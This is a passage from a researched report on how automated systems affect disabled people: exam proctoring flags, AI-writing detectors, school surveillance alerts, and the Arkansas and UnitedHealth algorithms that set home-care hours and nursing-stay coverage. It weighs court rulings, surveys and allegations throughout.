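Complaints by advocacy groups are the weakest evidence. In December 2020, the privacy group EPIC asked the attorney general of the District of Columbia to act against five proctoring companies: Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. EPIC alleged that the companies collected too much biometric data and relied on unproven and potentially biased AI. Brown and colleagues cite a survey by the National Disabled Law Students Association, whose respondents expected proctoring of the 2020 bar exam to penalise longer bathroom breaks, screen readers and dictation software. These concerns are credible, but they do not show how often the software flags anyone.

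The University of Texas at Austin Student Government and Senate of College Councils' *Joint Resolution in Support of Abolishing the Use of Invasive Proctoring Software* reports a survey of 828 students from about 2021. About 39% of disabled students believed that proctoring software had wrongly flagged them at least once, compared with about 22% of other students. Some may have suspected flags that never existed, and others may not have been told about real ones. The organisers also wanted a ban on the software, and students with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. The comparison is therefore rough, but the gap is large enough to justify a proper measurement.

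No college or company appears to have published flag rates by disability. Researchers have compared flags by skin colour, and Kwapisz and colleagues report agreement that proctoring software is more likely to flag students with darker skin. A college could make the same comparison for disability by matching its flags to its accommodation records. The comparison would miss disabled students who never registered for accommodations, and the college would have to protect confidential records.

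Official findings are firmer, but they are more about access than false suspicion. In August 2020, the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, moved its exams onto computers, with remote proctoring for candidates at home. The Legal Services Board's *LSB response to the BSB publishing an independent review* reports that the review found a disproportionate negative impact on students who needed adjustments, particularly disabled students. The Bar Standards Board (2021) apologised and adopted an action plan. About 75% of the exams were completed, and the regulator's chair said the review supported the decision to use remote proctoring. According to the Law Gazette, the reviewers said only a tribunal could decide whether the regulator had broken its duty to make adjustments.

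A message from the University of Colorado Boulder said that its tests had confirmed accessibility problems in Proctorio that might prevent some students from using the software, and that it had advised instructors to make other arrangements for them. A student posted the message on the petition page *Stop Use of Proctorio at CU Boulder over Privacy Concerns*.

A settlement may give blind students at Oregon State University more protection. The National Federation of the Blind's *Resolution Agreement* (2026) generally requires the university to buy student software that meets accessibility standards, and someone other than the vendor must verify the vendor's claims. If a blind student cannot use a program and the university cannot provide an equally effective alternative, it must not use the program in that student's course sections. The university denied the allegations about inaccessible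 materials and technology that led to the agreement, and settled without an admission. The agreement's terms are broad enough to cover exam software, but a program that works perfectly with a screen reader could still flag a blind student for not looking at the screen.

*Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, guidance the U.S. Department of Education issued in November 2024, describes a hypothetical student who fails an exam because software mistakes eye movements caused by her vision impairment for cheating. The university ignores her request for an exemption. The department said a complaint about this would justify opening an investigation. It has since rescinded the guidance, but the law it interpreted, which bars disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, remains in force.

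### How style can look like AI

AI-writing detectors examine a finished text. One common measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Another measure, burstiness, is how much sentences vary, for instance in length. AI-generated text tends to score low on both, but careful or formulaic human writing can too.

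Some autistic students and academics have blamed false accusations of using AI on their formal or repetitive style. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums about autism and 12 general forums. They used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut about 33,000 longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

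A student submits many essays, so small error rates add up. If the second pair of rates applied to coursework and each essay carried an independent risk, 16% of autistic students and 11% of others would be falsely flagged at least once in ten essays. But a person's style is fairly constant, so the errors might fall repeatedly on fewer students.

The experiment does not show that those rates apply to coursework. The researchers had no diagnoses and treated forum membership as a sign of autism, which probably blurred any difference between the groups. The forums also covered different subjects, and some recent posts may have been written by AI. Perplexity and burstiness were about the same in both groups, or slightly higher in the autism forums, which counts against the theory that autistic writing looks artificial because it is predictable.

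A GPT-2 detector is also a poor guide to current products. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic documents, before and after professional editing. Although the author and content stayed the same, editing lowered scores from some detectors and raised them from others, by enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. The paper concerns non-native English writers, but its result suggests that help with spelling and phrasing could also change a dyslexic student's score. No published study appears to have tested current detectors on essays by writers with confirmed autism or dyslexia.

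LAist describes a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology in which parents of disabled students were more likely to report that their children had been disciplined over AI. Some of the difference may come from greater use, since 72% of disabled students had used generative AI, compared with 58% of all students. A higher rate of discipline would therefore not be enough to show that software mistakes disability for cheating.

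### Orion Newby's essay

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), Judge Randy Sue Marber describes the case of Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York. Newby belonged to a university support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. In November 2024, he submitted a history essay written with help from one of the programme's tutors. The detector Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and his professor gave it a zero.

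Newby denied using AI. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship. At least one of the three detectors was badly wrong, though the disagreement does not show which. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. His professor then emailed that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged Newby to contest the finding. The university rejected the appeal.

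On 28 January 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and failed to consider the other detectors' results. The official who issued the decision had also handled the appeal against it.

Marber decided that Adelphi had acted without a rational basis and had broken its own rules. She did not find that Newby had avoided using AI, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* says the court did. She also did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or on disability discrimination. The record does not show that autism caused the score. The professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing aid, but denied that AI wrote the essay. *Adelphi student sues university over allegations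 he used AI to write essay* (Roth, 2025) reports the university's claim that the essay was "too advanced" for a first-year student, but a tutor's help could also explain that.

### An accusation based on human judgement

A student identified as Jane Doe, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, sued the University of Michigan in February 2026, alleging disability discrimination after instructors accused her of using AI for at least five essays (El-Yaouti, 2026, *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability*). According to The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*, she says the instructors mistook traits of her disabilities for signs of AI, and that the university blocked her from graduating despite her proof. She also alleges that it denied her accommodations during the appeal.

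These are allegations. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells services to students, lists the case as pending, says the judge refused an injunction, and names no detector. If none was used, the dispute is about how instructors read her prose, and banning detectors would not have prevented it. The tracker also says no court has yet held a detector itself unlawful, because the decisions so far have depended on whether the school's procedure was fair.

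According to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a federal court in Minnesota sided with the University of Minnesota after it expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam.

### Whether human review corrects the errors

Vendors answer that people make the final decision. Smarter Services says its software never stops an exam because of repetitive movements, and that an instructor who sees the accommodation note would not penalise the student. ProctorU says it accommodates disabled test-takers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock Accessibility and Usability Information (Student)* says some false positives are expected. It tells instructors to treat the results only as a reference and to consider the effects of disability, which they can do only if they know the student is disabled.

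An audit at the University of Iowa, cited by the digital-rights group EFF, found that only 14% of faculty members analysed the results they received from Proctorio. EFF concludes that students have often been punished because of false flags. The audit alone cannot establish this, because an instructor who ignores the results may also ignore the flags. It does show that instructors review results much less dependably than the vendors' description implies. A ProctorU spokesperson called it "unreasonable and unfair" to punish students without watching the video.

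Someone reviewing a proctoring flag can check the recording, but someone reviewing an AI-writing score has no comparable evidence. A plagiarism checker can show the passage a student copied, but Chambers and Kelley point out that an AI detector gives only a prediction and a probability. They also cite research in which people were no better than software at recognising AI text, and often worse. Adelphi's faculty reviewers upheld the accusation against Newby, and it took him a lawsuit and more than a year to get it reversed.

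A conversation can work better than detection software. NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025) describes a Maryland pupil whose teacher dropped an accusation of AI use after a meeting. The pupil now runs every assignment through several AI detectors before submitting it. Her school district advises teachers not to rely on these tools, but more than 40% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used them in the previous school year.

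Schools also have to weigh the cheating they would miss without these tools. In the survey LAist describes, 19% of students said they had submitted a paper written with AI. Most of the students Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed accepted some loss of privacy to prevent cheating, or at least understood the reason for it. One valued remote testing because it let her take a quiz from hospital. But Kwapisz and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive on whether proctoring works better than a placebo, which weakens the case for making disabled students bear its errors.

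## School software that reports pupils' messages to staff and police

Many American schools use software to scan what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices, often at night and at weekends. The stated aim is to find children who may hurt themselves or others. An alert may lead to a talk with a counsellor, but some have led to an arrest or an involuntary psychiatric examination.

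Gaggle, one of the main companies, monitors about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by the Associated Press (AP) and The Seattle Times. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 89% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 said their school monitored pupils' online activity, while only half of parents said the same of their child's school. These figures come from surveys that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) ran in the summer of 2025.

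### From a message to an alert

Gaggle scans the emails, documents and chats in pupils' school accounts. GoGuardian, a competitor, works largely through the browser and records pupils' searches and the pages they open. Such software looks for particular words, or scores each passage for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Companies seldom reveal how often their alerts are false. The AP reporter Lurye (2025) explains in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that outsiders can find out only if a school district keeps its own count.

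At Gaggle, human reviewers check what the software flags before the company alerts the school. If they think a child is in immediate danger, they phone school staff, and if nobody answers they may ask police to check on the child. O'Daffer and Bloss studied the websites of 14 monitoring companies in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025). Ten companies reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six reported having a human review team. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, and two said that their own staff responded to crises and could contact police at their discretion.

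Some schools send alerts to police when staff are off duty. In a survey reported in *Off Task* (Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman, 2023), 39% of teachers at schools that monitored pupils outside school hours said police received alerts at those times. *Your Kids Are Being Watched* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter, reports that GoGuardian alerts in Baltimore reached school police on nights and weekends.

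State law can also require a school to involve police. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. That August, a 13-year-old girl at a Tennessee school that used Gaggle was chatting with friends who had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished staff had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

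### What happened to the alerts in two districts

Lawrence, Kansas, is one of the few districts whose records can be used to calculate how many alerts were nonissues. According to the records, which the AP obtained through a public records request, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of these, roughly 800, to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. One former pupil told the AP that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

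At most about 400 alerts, a third of the total, concerned a real problem, and many of those may have been minor. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but do not say over what period. If there had been 50 in the same ten months, they would have made up about 4% of the alerts. The district later changed the software's settings to reduce false alarms, so its present figures may be better. Nobody can calculate from these records how many pupils in danger the software missed.

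In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Baker Act, about one for every seven alerts. The Act is a state law that lets the authorities hold people for a mental-health examination against their will. Lurye took these figures from officers' statements at public meetings of the Board of Education. The district did not comment, and no published records appear to confirm them.

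Polk's ratio of one examination for every seven alerts probably does not apply to Gaggle's alerts in general. Lawrence, which has only around 10,000 pupils, received more alerts in ten months than Polk's safety programme did in four years. Relative to the number of pupils, the difference is about a hundredfold. The most likely explanation is that Polk's officers counted only the alerts that reached the safety programme after someone had discarded the rest. The rate of examinations among everything the software flagged could therefore be much lower.

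The 72 cases are not confirmed risks, because an officer can start a Baker Act examination, which may last up to 72 hours, on the belief that a person is mentally ill and likely to come to harm or cause it. The alerts cannot be judged right or wrong without knowing what the doctors concluded. An unnecessary examination does more damage than an unnecessary chat with a counsellor. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and do not feel it helped them.

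### How good the case for monitoring is

Supporters of monitoring argue that a child may type something late at night that she has told nobody, and that staff can resolve a false alarm with a short conversation, but a child may die if they miss a warning. Patterson compares leaving children unmonitored online to leaving them in a playground without fences or supervisors. Even if only 4% of alerts concerned an imminent threat, a school might reasonably accept 24 unnecessary conversations for one that mattered. The argument is much weaker if the usual response is a police visit to the child's home.

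Schools and companies report that the software has prevented suicides, and some of these reports are probably true. But staff can seldom check what a child would have done without the alert, or whether a friend or parent would have noticed. A district of 100,000 pupils might lose only a handful of children to suicide in a year, so a fall in one district could easily be due to chance. A convincing test would have to compare many districts with and without the software.

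The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* says there is little evidence that the monitoring software is effective, and reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation raised concerns about privacy, biased algorithms and the involvement of police. O'Daffer and Bloss also say there is little research on whether it works. Monitoring may still help, but schools have bought the software for most American teenagers without knowing whether it reduces suicide.

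### Where disability enters

When staff or police treat a pupil as mentally ill because of a self-harm alert, they are inferring a disability from what she wrote. The Facebook study of depression described earlier used posts that patients had agreed to share, whereas a school receives the alert with the pupil's name attached. If the school excludes her because it believes she has a lasting mental illness, the "regarded as" ground in the ADA may protect her, even if she was only quoting a song.

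A pupil's message to a friend also becomes a school record, which can reach people outside the school. Newsday reports that when The Seattle Times and the AP requested monitoring records, they accidentally received access to almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted documents about pupils. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

Monitoring software may also misread pupils' messages, especially those of autistic pupils. Some autistic pupils repeat lines from films or games, take phrases literally, or write at length about a fixed interest, which may be weapons or disasters. A teacher who knows the child would recognise this, but a classifier or a company's reviewer has only the text. Pupils who type because speaking is difficult also leave a written record of remarks that others would make aloud. No published study appears to have measured how often monitoring software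 flags autistic pupils, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

When a school reports a disabled pupil to police for a crime, federal law requires it to send the authorities copies of her special-education records, as far as privacy law permits, so that they can take the disability into account. But an officer might see a behaviour plan that describes outbursts, written to help teachers prevent them, as confirmation that a threat was serious.

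Schools must consider whether a disability caused a pupil's behaviour before removing the pupil for more than ten school days, but police do not have to do so before an arrest. Florida's Baker Act does set a limit. Its definition of mental illness excludes developmental disabilities, including autism, so autistic behaviour alone is not a lawful ground for an examination under the Act. Whether schools respect such limits is disputed. SPLC (2024), the Southern Poverty Law Center's account of school discipline in Florida, mentions a 2021 lawsuit against Palm Beach County on behalf of pupils with disabilities, over how they were treated. Boyd was one of the lawyers in the case, which was not about monitoring software.

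### Surveys of disabled pupils and their teachers

CDT has surveyed pupils and teachers about monitoring every year since 2022. In most of the surveys, "disabled pupils" means those with an individualized education program (IEP) or a 504 plan, which are written plans for supporting a pupil's disability at school. The 2022 pupil figures instead compare pupils who reported a learning difference with those who did not.

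| Year | Who answered | Answer | Disabled pupils, or teachers who work with them | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pupils | Do not share true thoughts online because of monitoring | 61% | 43% |
| 2022 | Teachers | Police contacted a pupil after an alert | 50% | 37% |
| 2023 | Pupils | School monitors their activity | 89% | 78% |
| 2023 | Teachers | Know of a pupil whom police contacted after an alert | 46% | 30% |
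| 2023 | Teachers | Know of a pupil punished for reacting badly when confronted | 44% | 32% |
| 2024 | Pupils | Trouble over a reaction when confronted | 33% | 27% |
| 2025 | Pupils | Concerned about the privacy of their school data | 60% | 42% |

The 2022 figures come from CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022), a brief on disabled pupils. Government Technology reports that CDT's surveys that year covered more than 1,000 teachers and 860 high-school pupils. The 2023 figures on police contact come from a CDT summary (2023). The 2024 figures come from *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), which is based on surveys of 1,316 high-school pupils and 1,006 teachers. The 2025 sample had 806 teachers and 1,030 pupils, including 394 with a plan and 632 without one.

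A teacher who knows of one case answers yes, and several teachers at a school may have the same child in mind, so the answers do not mean that police contacted half of all disabled pupils. Some of the gap in reported police contact may exist because special-education teachers hear about more cases. In 2022, 43% of teachers of disabled pupils said they were responsible for responding to mental-health alerts, compared with 27% of other teachers. The question about police contact also did not ask whether the pupil had a disability.

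Pupils' own answers avoid part of this problem, but the 2024 gap is small. About 1,129 of the pupils surveyed said their school monitored them. If 38% of those had a plan, as in the 2025 sample, the six-point gap would have a margin of error of about five and a half points. The gap may be real, and it would be consistent with some disabled pupils finding it hard to stay calm when an adult confronts them unexpectedly. The 2025 report does not show whether the gap is real, because it does not compare discipline or police contact for disabled and other pupils.

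Better evidence would start with figures on arrests and referrals to police. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, recommended that the Department of Education collect these figures by race for disabled pupils who have 504 plans. The department agreed, but the recommendation was still open in December 2024. Schools would also have to record whether each case began with a software alert.

Parents of disabled pupils support monitoring more than other parents do. In 2022, 70% of them agreed that its benefits outweighed concerns about privacy, compared with 60% of other parents, although 65% were also concerned about it. Their children may be at greater risk of bullying or self-harm, and a parent may prefer many false alarms to one missed warning. Disabled pupils are warier of monitoring than their parents are. Those who keep their true thoughts off school devices may lose an outlet, and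 the software is then less likely to detect that they need help.

### The Pasco County list

Monitoring software responds to something a child wrote, whereas the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, tried to identify future offenders from records that other people had made about children. In November 2020, the Tampa Bay Times reported that the office kept a list of 420 schoolchildren it thought might turn to crime, without their families' knowledge. The office combined its own files with school data on marks, attendance and discipline, and with child-welfare records that showed whether a child had suffered abuse or neglect. It said it used the list to offer children mentoring and other help.

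In 2011 the office began a separate programme that ranked people it considered likely to offend again, mainly on their criminal histories. Deputies visited them at home repeatedly, without a warrant or a particular crime to investigate. The newspaper found that the programme had targeted almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18.

The school district restricted the sheriff's access to its records in 2021, after the reports. Four residents sued over the home visits, and the sheriff's office said in 2023 that it had ended that programme. In a settlement in December 2024, the office paid $105,000 and admitted that the visits had violated residents' constitutional rights, but the admission did not cover the list of schoolchildren.

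Much less is known about disabled children on that list. The criteria the newspaper described did not include disability, but poor marks, absences and disciplinary records can all be proxies for it. A child may miss school for medical treatment, fail a course because nobody has recognised her dyslexia, or be punished for behaviour caused by her disability. The sheriff's office did not release the names, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 420 had a disability or compare them with other pupils.

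Staff can sometimes clear up a false alert by reading the whole conversation, as they could have done in Tennessee. But a child on a list like Pasco's has no message to explain, and cannot protect herself by keeping quiet. The practice has continued since the Pasco programme ended. In the 2025 survey, 20% of teachers said their school or district analysed pupils' data to predict who was more likely to commit a crime or act of violence, the same share as in 2024.

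## Algorithms that set hours of home care and length of treatment

People who need help with tasks such as getting out of bed have to describe their disability to whoever pays for the help, and software may then estimate how much they need. In Arkansas, software set the number of hours an aide could spend with a disabled person at home. At UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, software estimates how long patients will stay in a nursing facility, and some patients allege that the company stops paying because of those estimates.

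### From a questionnaire to weekly hours

Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes, helps disabled people in Arkansas live at home by paying for aides. The Markup (2020) explains that until 2016 a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of care they would get. The state then adopted Resource Utilization Groups, a method from interRAI, an international network of researchers.

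Under the new method, an assessor asked a fixed set of questions and entered the answers in a form. The software used about 60 symptoms, conditions and other facts from the form, according to Lecher (2018) in The Verge article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. These included treatments that require a lot of care, such as a ventilator, and scores for how much help the person needed with everyday tasks such as eating. Fixed rules sorted each person into a group, and each group had a set number of hours of care that the assessor could not change.

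Sorting people into groups makes small differences in their scores matter. Lecher reports that scoring three instead of four on a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

### Tammy Dobbs's hours before and after

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. After she joined the programme in 2008, a nurse gave her 56 hours of home care a week, the maximum. An aide got her up at eight in the morning, came back at lunchtime and again in the evening to make dinner and put her to bed, where she stayed for 11 hours until the aide came back. In 2016, an assessor entered her answers into a computer, and the software gave her 32 hours a week.

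| | Nurse's decision | Software's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 56 | 32 |
| Average hours a day | 8 | 4.6 |
| Average visit, with three a day | 2 hours 40 minutes | About 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Waking hours alone each day | 5 | 8.4 |
| Hours a year | 2,912 | 1,664 |

Dobbs lost 43% of her care, although her cerebral palsy is permanent and her needs had not shrunk. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of a later court ruling, people who sued the state alleged that it had cut their hours by an average of 43%. They said they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and missed treatments.

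Tech Policy Press reports that the change cut hours for nearly half of the people in the programme. State officials told Lecher that many others had gained hours, but recipients said the state could not produce data on either the cuts or the increases.

### The errors that the lawsuits exposed

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, sued the state in federal court. In *Order*, a ruling in the case, Marshall names two people whose care the state had reduced: Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had led the method's design, agreed in court to work out Jacobs's group by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation for her and said the state would restore her hours.

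The case also revealed that the software company had installed a version that ignored diabetes-related problems. Someone had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and lowered most of their hours. Dobbs may have been one of them, but the error would not necessarily explain her whole cut.

Correct code could also give a poor result if an answer on the form was misleading. Lecher describes an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, found that the same people received very different scores at different assessments even though their condition had not changed.

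Tech Policy Press points out that a person who wins an appeal gets her own care back, but the algorithm stays the same for everyone else. The coding errors were discovered because lawyers could question the method's designer in court, which few people appealing alone could arrange.

### What the courts decided

In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected Ledgerwood and other plaintiffs from the new system. On 14 May 2018, county judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula until it had adopted the rules properly. He found that the state had not given the public adequate notice before introducing them. His ruling did not depend on whether the formula was accurate or discriminated against disabled people.

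The state soon brought the formula back through an emergency rule, and Griffen held the state in contempt of court for "willful defiance". The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2 in April 2019 because the emergency rule complied with his order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The state then replaced the formula with a simpler algorithm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says the new system classified 30% of the people in the programme as entirely ineligible. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. Winning the first case gave the plaintiffs a say in how the state adopted its rules but did not guarantee anyone a particular amount of care.

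### How nH Predict estimates a nursing stay

Medicare is the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract. After a stroke or a fall, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation. The insurer decides whether to pay for the stay and for how long.

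UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, in 2020. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and families of deceased patients describe nH Predict as a program that compares a person's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients, then estimates how long the person will need care and when they should be discharged.

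An estimate like this describes a group. Suppose 100 similar patients needed a median of 17 days of care. If an insurer stopped paying for everyone on day 17, it would cut off nearly half of them too early, even though the estimate was exactly right for the group. Whether a patient needs more time depends on things a database may lack, such as how well she climbed the stairs that morning.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth's managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the average of many patients, some could stay longer than predicted, but only if others left earlier.

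The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022, when he was 91. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a facility from 1 to 20 July, then told him that more days there were not medically necessary. His physical therapist noted weakness and reduced mobility. The family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023. The plaintiffs' account of his care does not include an nH Predict estimate, so they still have to show that the program influenced the decision.

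Members of a rival insurer, Humana, make similar allegations about the same program in *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023).

### What the 90% figure measures

News reports and social media posts often repeat that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the plaintiffs, who allege "upon information and belief" that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, makes the same point, although he is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. Because the figure covers only *appealed* denials, it does not directly show how many other denials were wrong or how well the program predicts a patient's stay.

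Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two reports by the health department's inspector general. Insurers denied 12% of requests for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. Patients appealed 18% of those denials, and 95% of the appeals succeeded.

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal and r the share of appeals that succeed. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one confirmed a correct decision, the true error rate would lie somewhere between

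a·r and a·r + (1 − a)

By the inspector general's figures, patients appealed 18% of denials and won 95% of those appeals. For every 1,000 denials, they won 171 appeals, and 820 denials went unexamined. The share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 99%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share below 95%. But very ill patients may be too weak to appeal even with a strong case.

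A reversal does not always show that the first decision was wrong. KFF suggests that an insurer may reverse its decision because an unresolved dispute goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's published rating. These figures are also about requests made before a stay begins, whereas most of the dispute over nH Predict is about when to end one.

The plaintiffs' own appeals succeeded less than 90% of the time. An independent reviewer reinstated Glennette Kell's coverage in September 2023 but two weeks later upheld a new decision to end it. Reviewers also sided with UnitedHealth against Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, both of whom later had serious falls at home. These results are weak evidence about patients in general, because people who won outright had less reason to sue.

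The plaintiffs' claim that only 0.2% of patients appeal is weaker still, because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance. But even at the 18% appeal rate in the inspector general's reports, more than four in five denials went unchallenged.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth says that doctors make every decision to deny care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care and who refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. It says the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. According to the company, coordinators use nH Predict's estimate to plan a patient's return home and to help decide when to review the case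 next.

That last use could matter a great deal even if the company's account is accurate. A review can end a patient's coverage, so a program that influences the date of the review also influences when she could lose it. The company's description cannot establish whether the doctors then decide independently.

While naviHealth was handling these cases, UnitedHealth's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The figures come from a Senate committee's investigation and are reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*. UnitedHealth had been using nH Predict since July 2019, so the program's introduction alone cannot explain the continued rise between 2020 and 2022. It was also automating other parts of the process at the time.

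The inspector general's reports also suggest that insurers deny a lot of care without nH Predict. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 54% of requests for intensive rehabilitation hospitals and 65% for long-term care hospitals. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either.

### Where the case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on care. The plaintiffs could therefore win or lose regardless of whether nH Predict is accurate. Neither claim concerns disability discrimination.

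The plaintiffs have had more success obtaining evidence than the applicants suing Workday. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also produce evaluations of the staff who made recommendations about care. It does not have to disclose the source code or data, so the plaintiffs may be unable to test the program's estimates directly.

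In its latest formal answer, filed on 4 September 2026, UnitedHealth denied that it had failed to review Lokken's records and argued that the case should not become a class action. The judge has not yet decided whether it can. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class status and told the parties to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September, she extended one deadline and asked for proposals on the others, so both dates may change.

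Medicare has barred insurers from using their own proprietary algorithms to make these decisions and requires a human to be involved, according to a Marketplace interview with Casey Ross, a reporter whose investigation prompted much of the attention to nH Predict. The rule has less effect if the human usually agrees with the software. In The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026), the law professor Jennifer Oliva argues that regulators should require safety checks before insurers use such software.

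### The case for rationing by formula

Arkansas said that letting nurses choose the hours invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of this. But the concern is reasonable, since two nurses can judge the same person differently, and a nurse who knows a client well may find it hard to refuse her. In 2018, a federal Medicaid official told Arkansas that it could not let nurses allocate hours at their own discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A published formula also lets an applicant check her result, which she cannot do with a nurse's impression.

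Arkansas gained little of this consistency in practice. Assessors still had to score each answer, and De Liban's repeated assessments suggest that their scores varied, which a standard calculation cannot correct. Applicants also could not easily check the results, since even the state had not noticed the coding errors.

Limited money is a stronger argument for a formula. If a programme's budget is fixed, an extra hour for one person means an hour less for someone else, and a formula at least applies the same priorities to everyone. However, sorting people by need does not settle how many hours each group should get, which depends on how much the state is willing to spend. A formula can therefore make a budget cut look like the result of a health assessment.

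The evidence on shorter nursing stays is more favourable to insurers. In a 2017 study of patients recovering from strokes, heart failure and joint replacements, Huckfeldt and colleagues found that Medicare Advantage members received less intensive care after leaving hospital than people in traditional Medicare, yet returned to hospital less often. Some long stays may therefore do little good. But the study did not test nH Predict, and the private plans may have had healthier members to begin with. A good average result could also hide serious harm to people whom an insurer sends home too soon.

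A better design would treat the formula's result as a starting point and let an assessor exceed it for published reasons, which she would record. The state could then see which needs the formula keeps missing, and applicants would know what evidence to bring.

### Whether insurers infer disability from online behaviour

No published case shows a health insurer inferring a disability from someone's online behaviour, as Morris feared, and then refusing cover or charging more. Arkansas's formula used answers that people gave to an assessor, and nH Predict uses clinical information.

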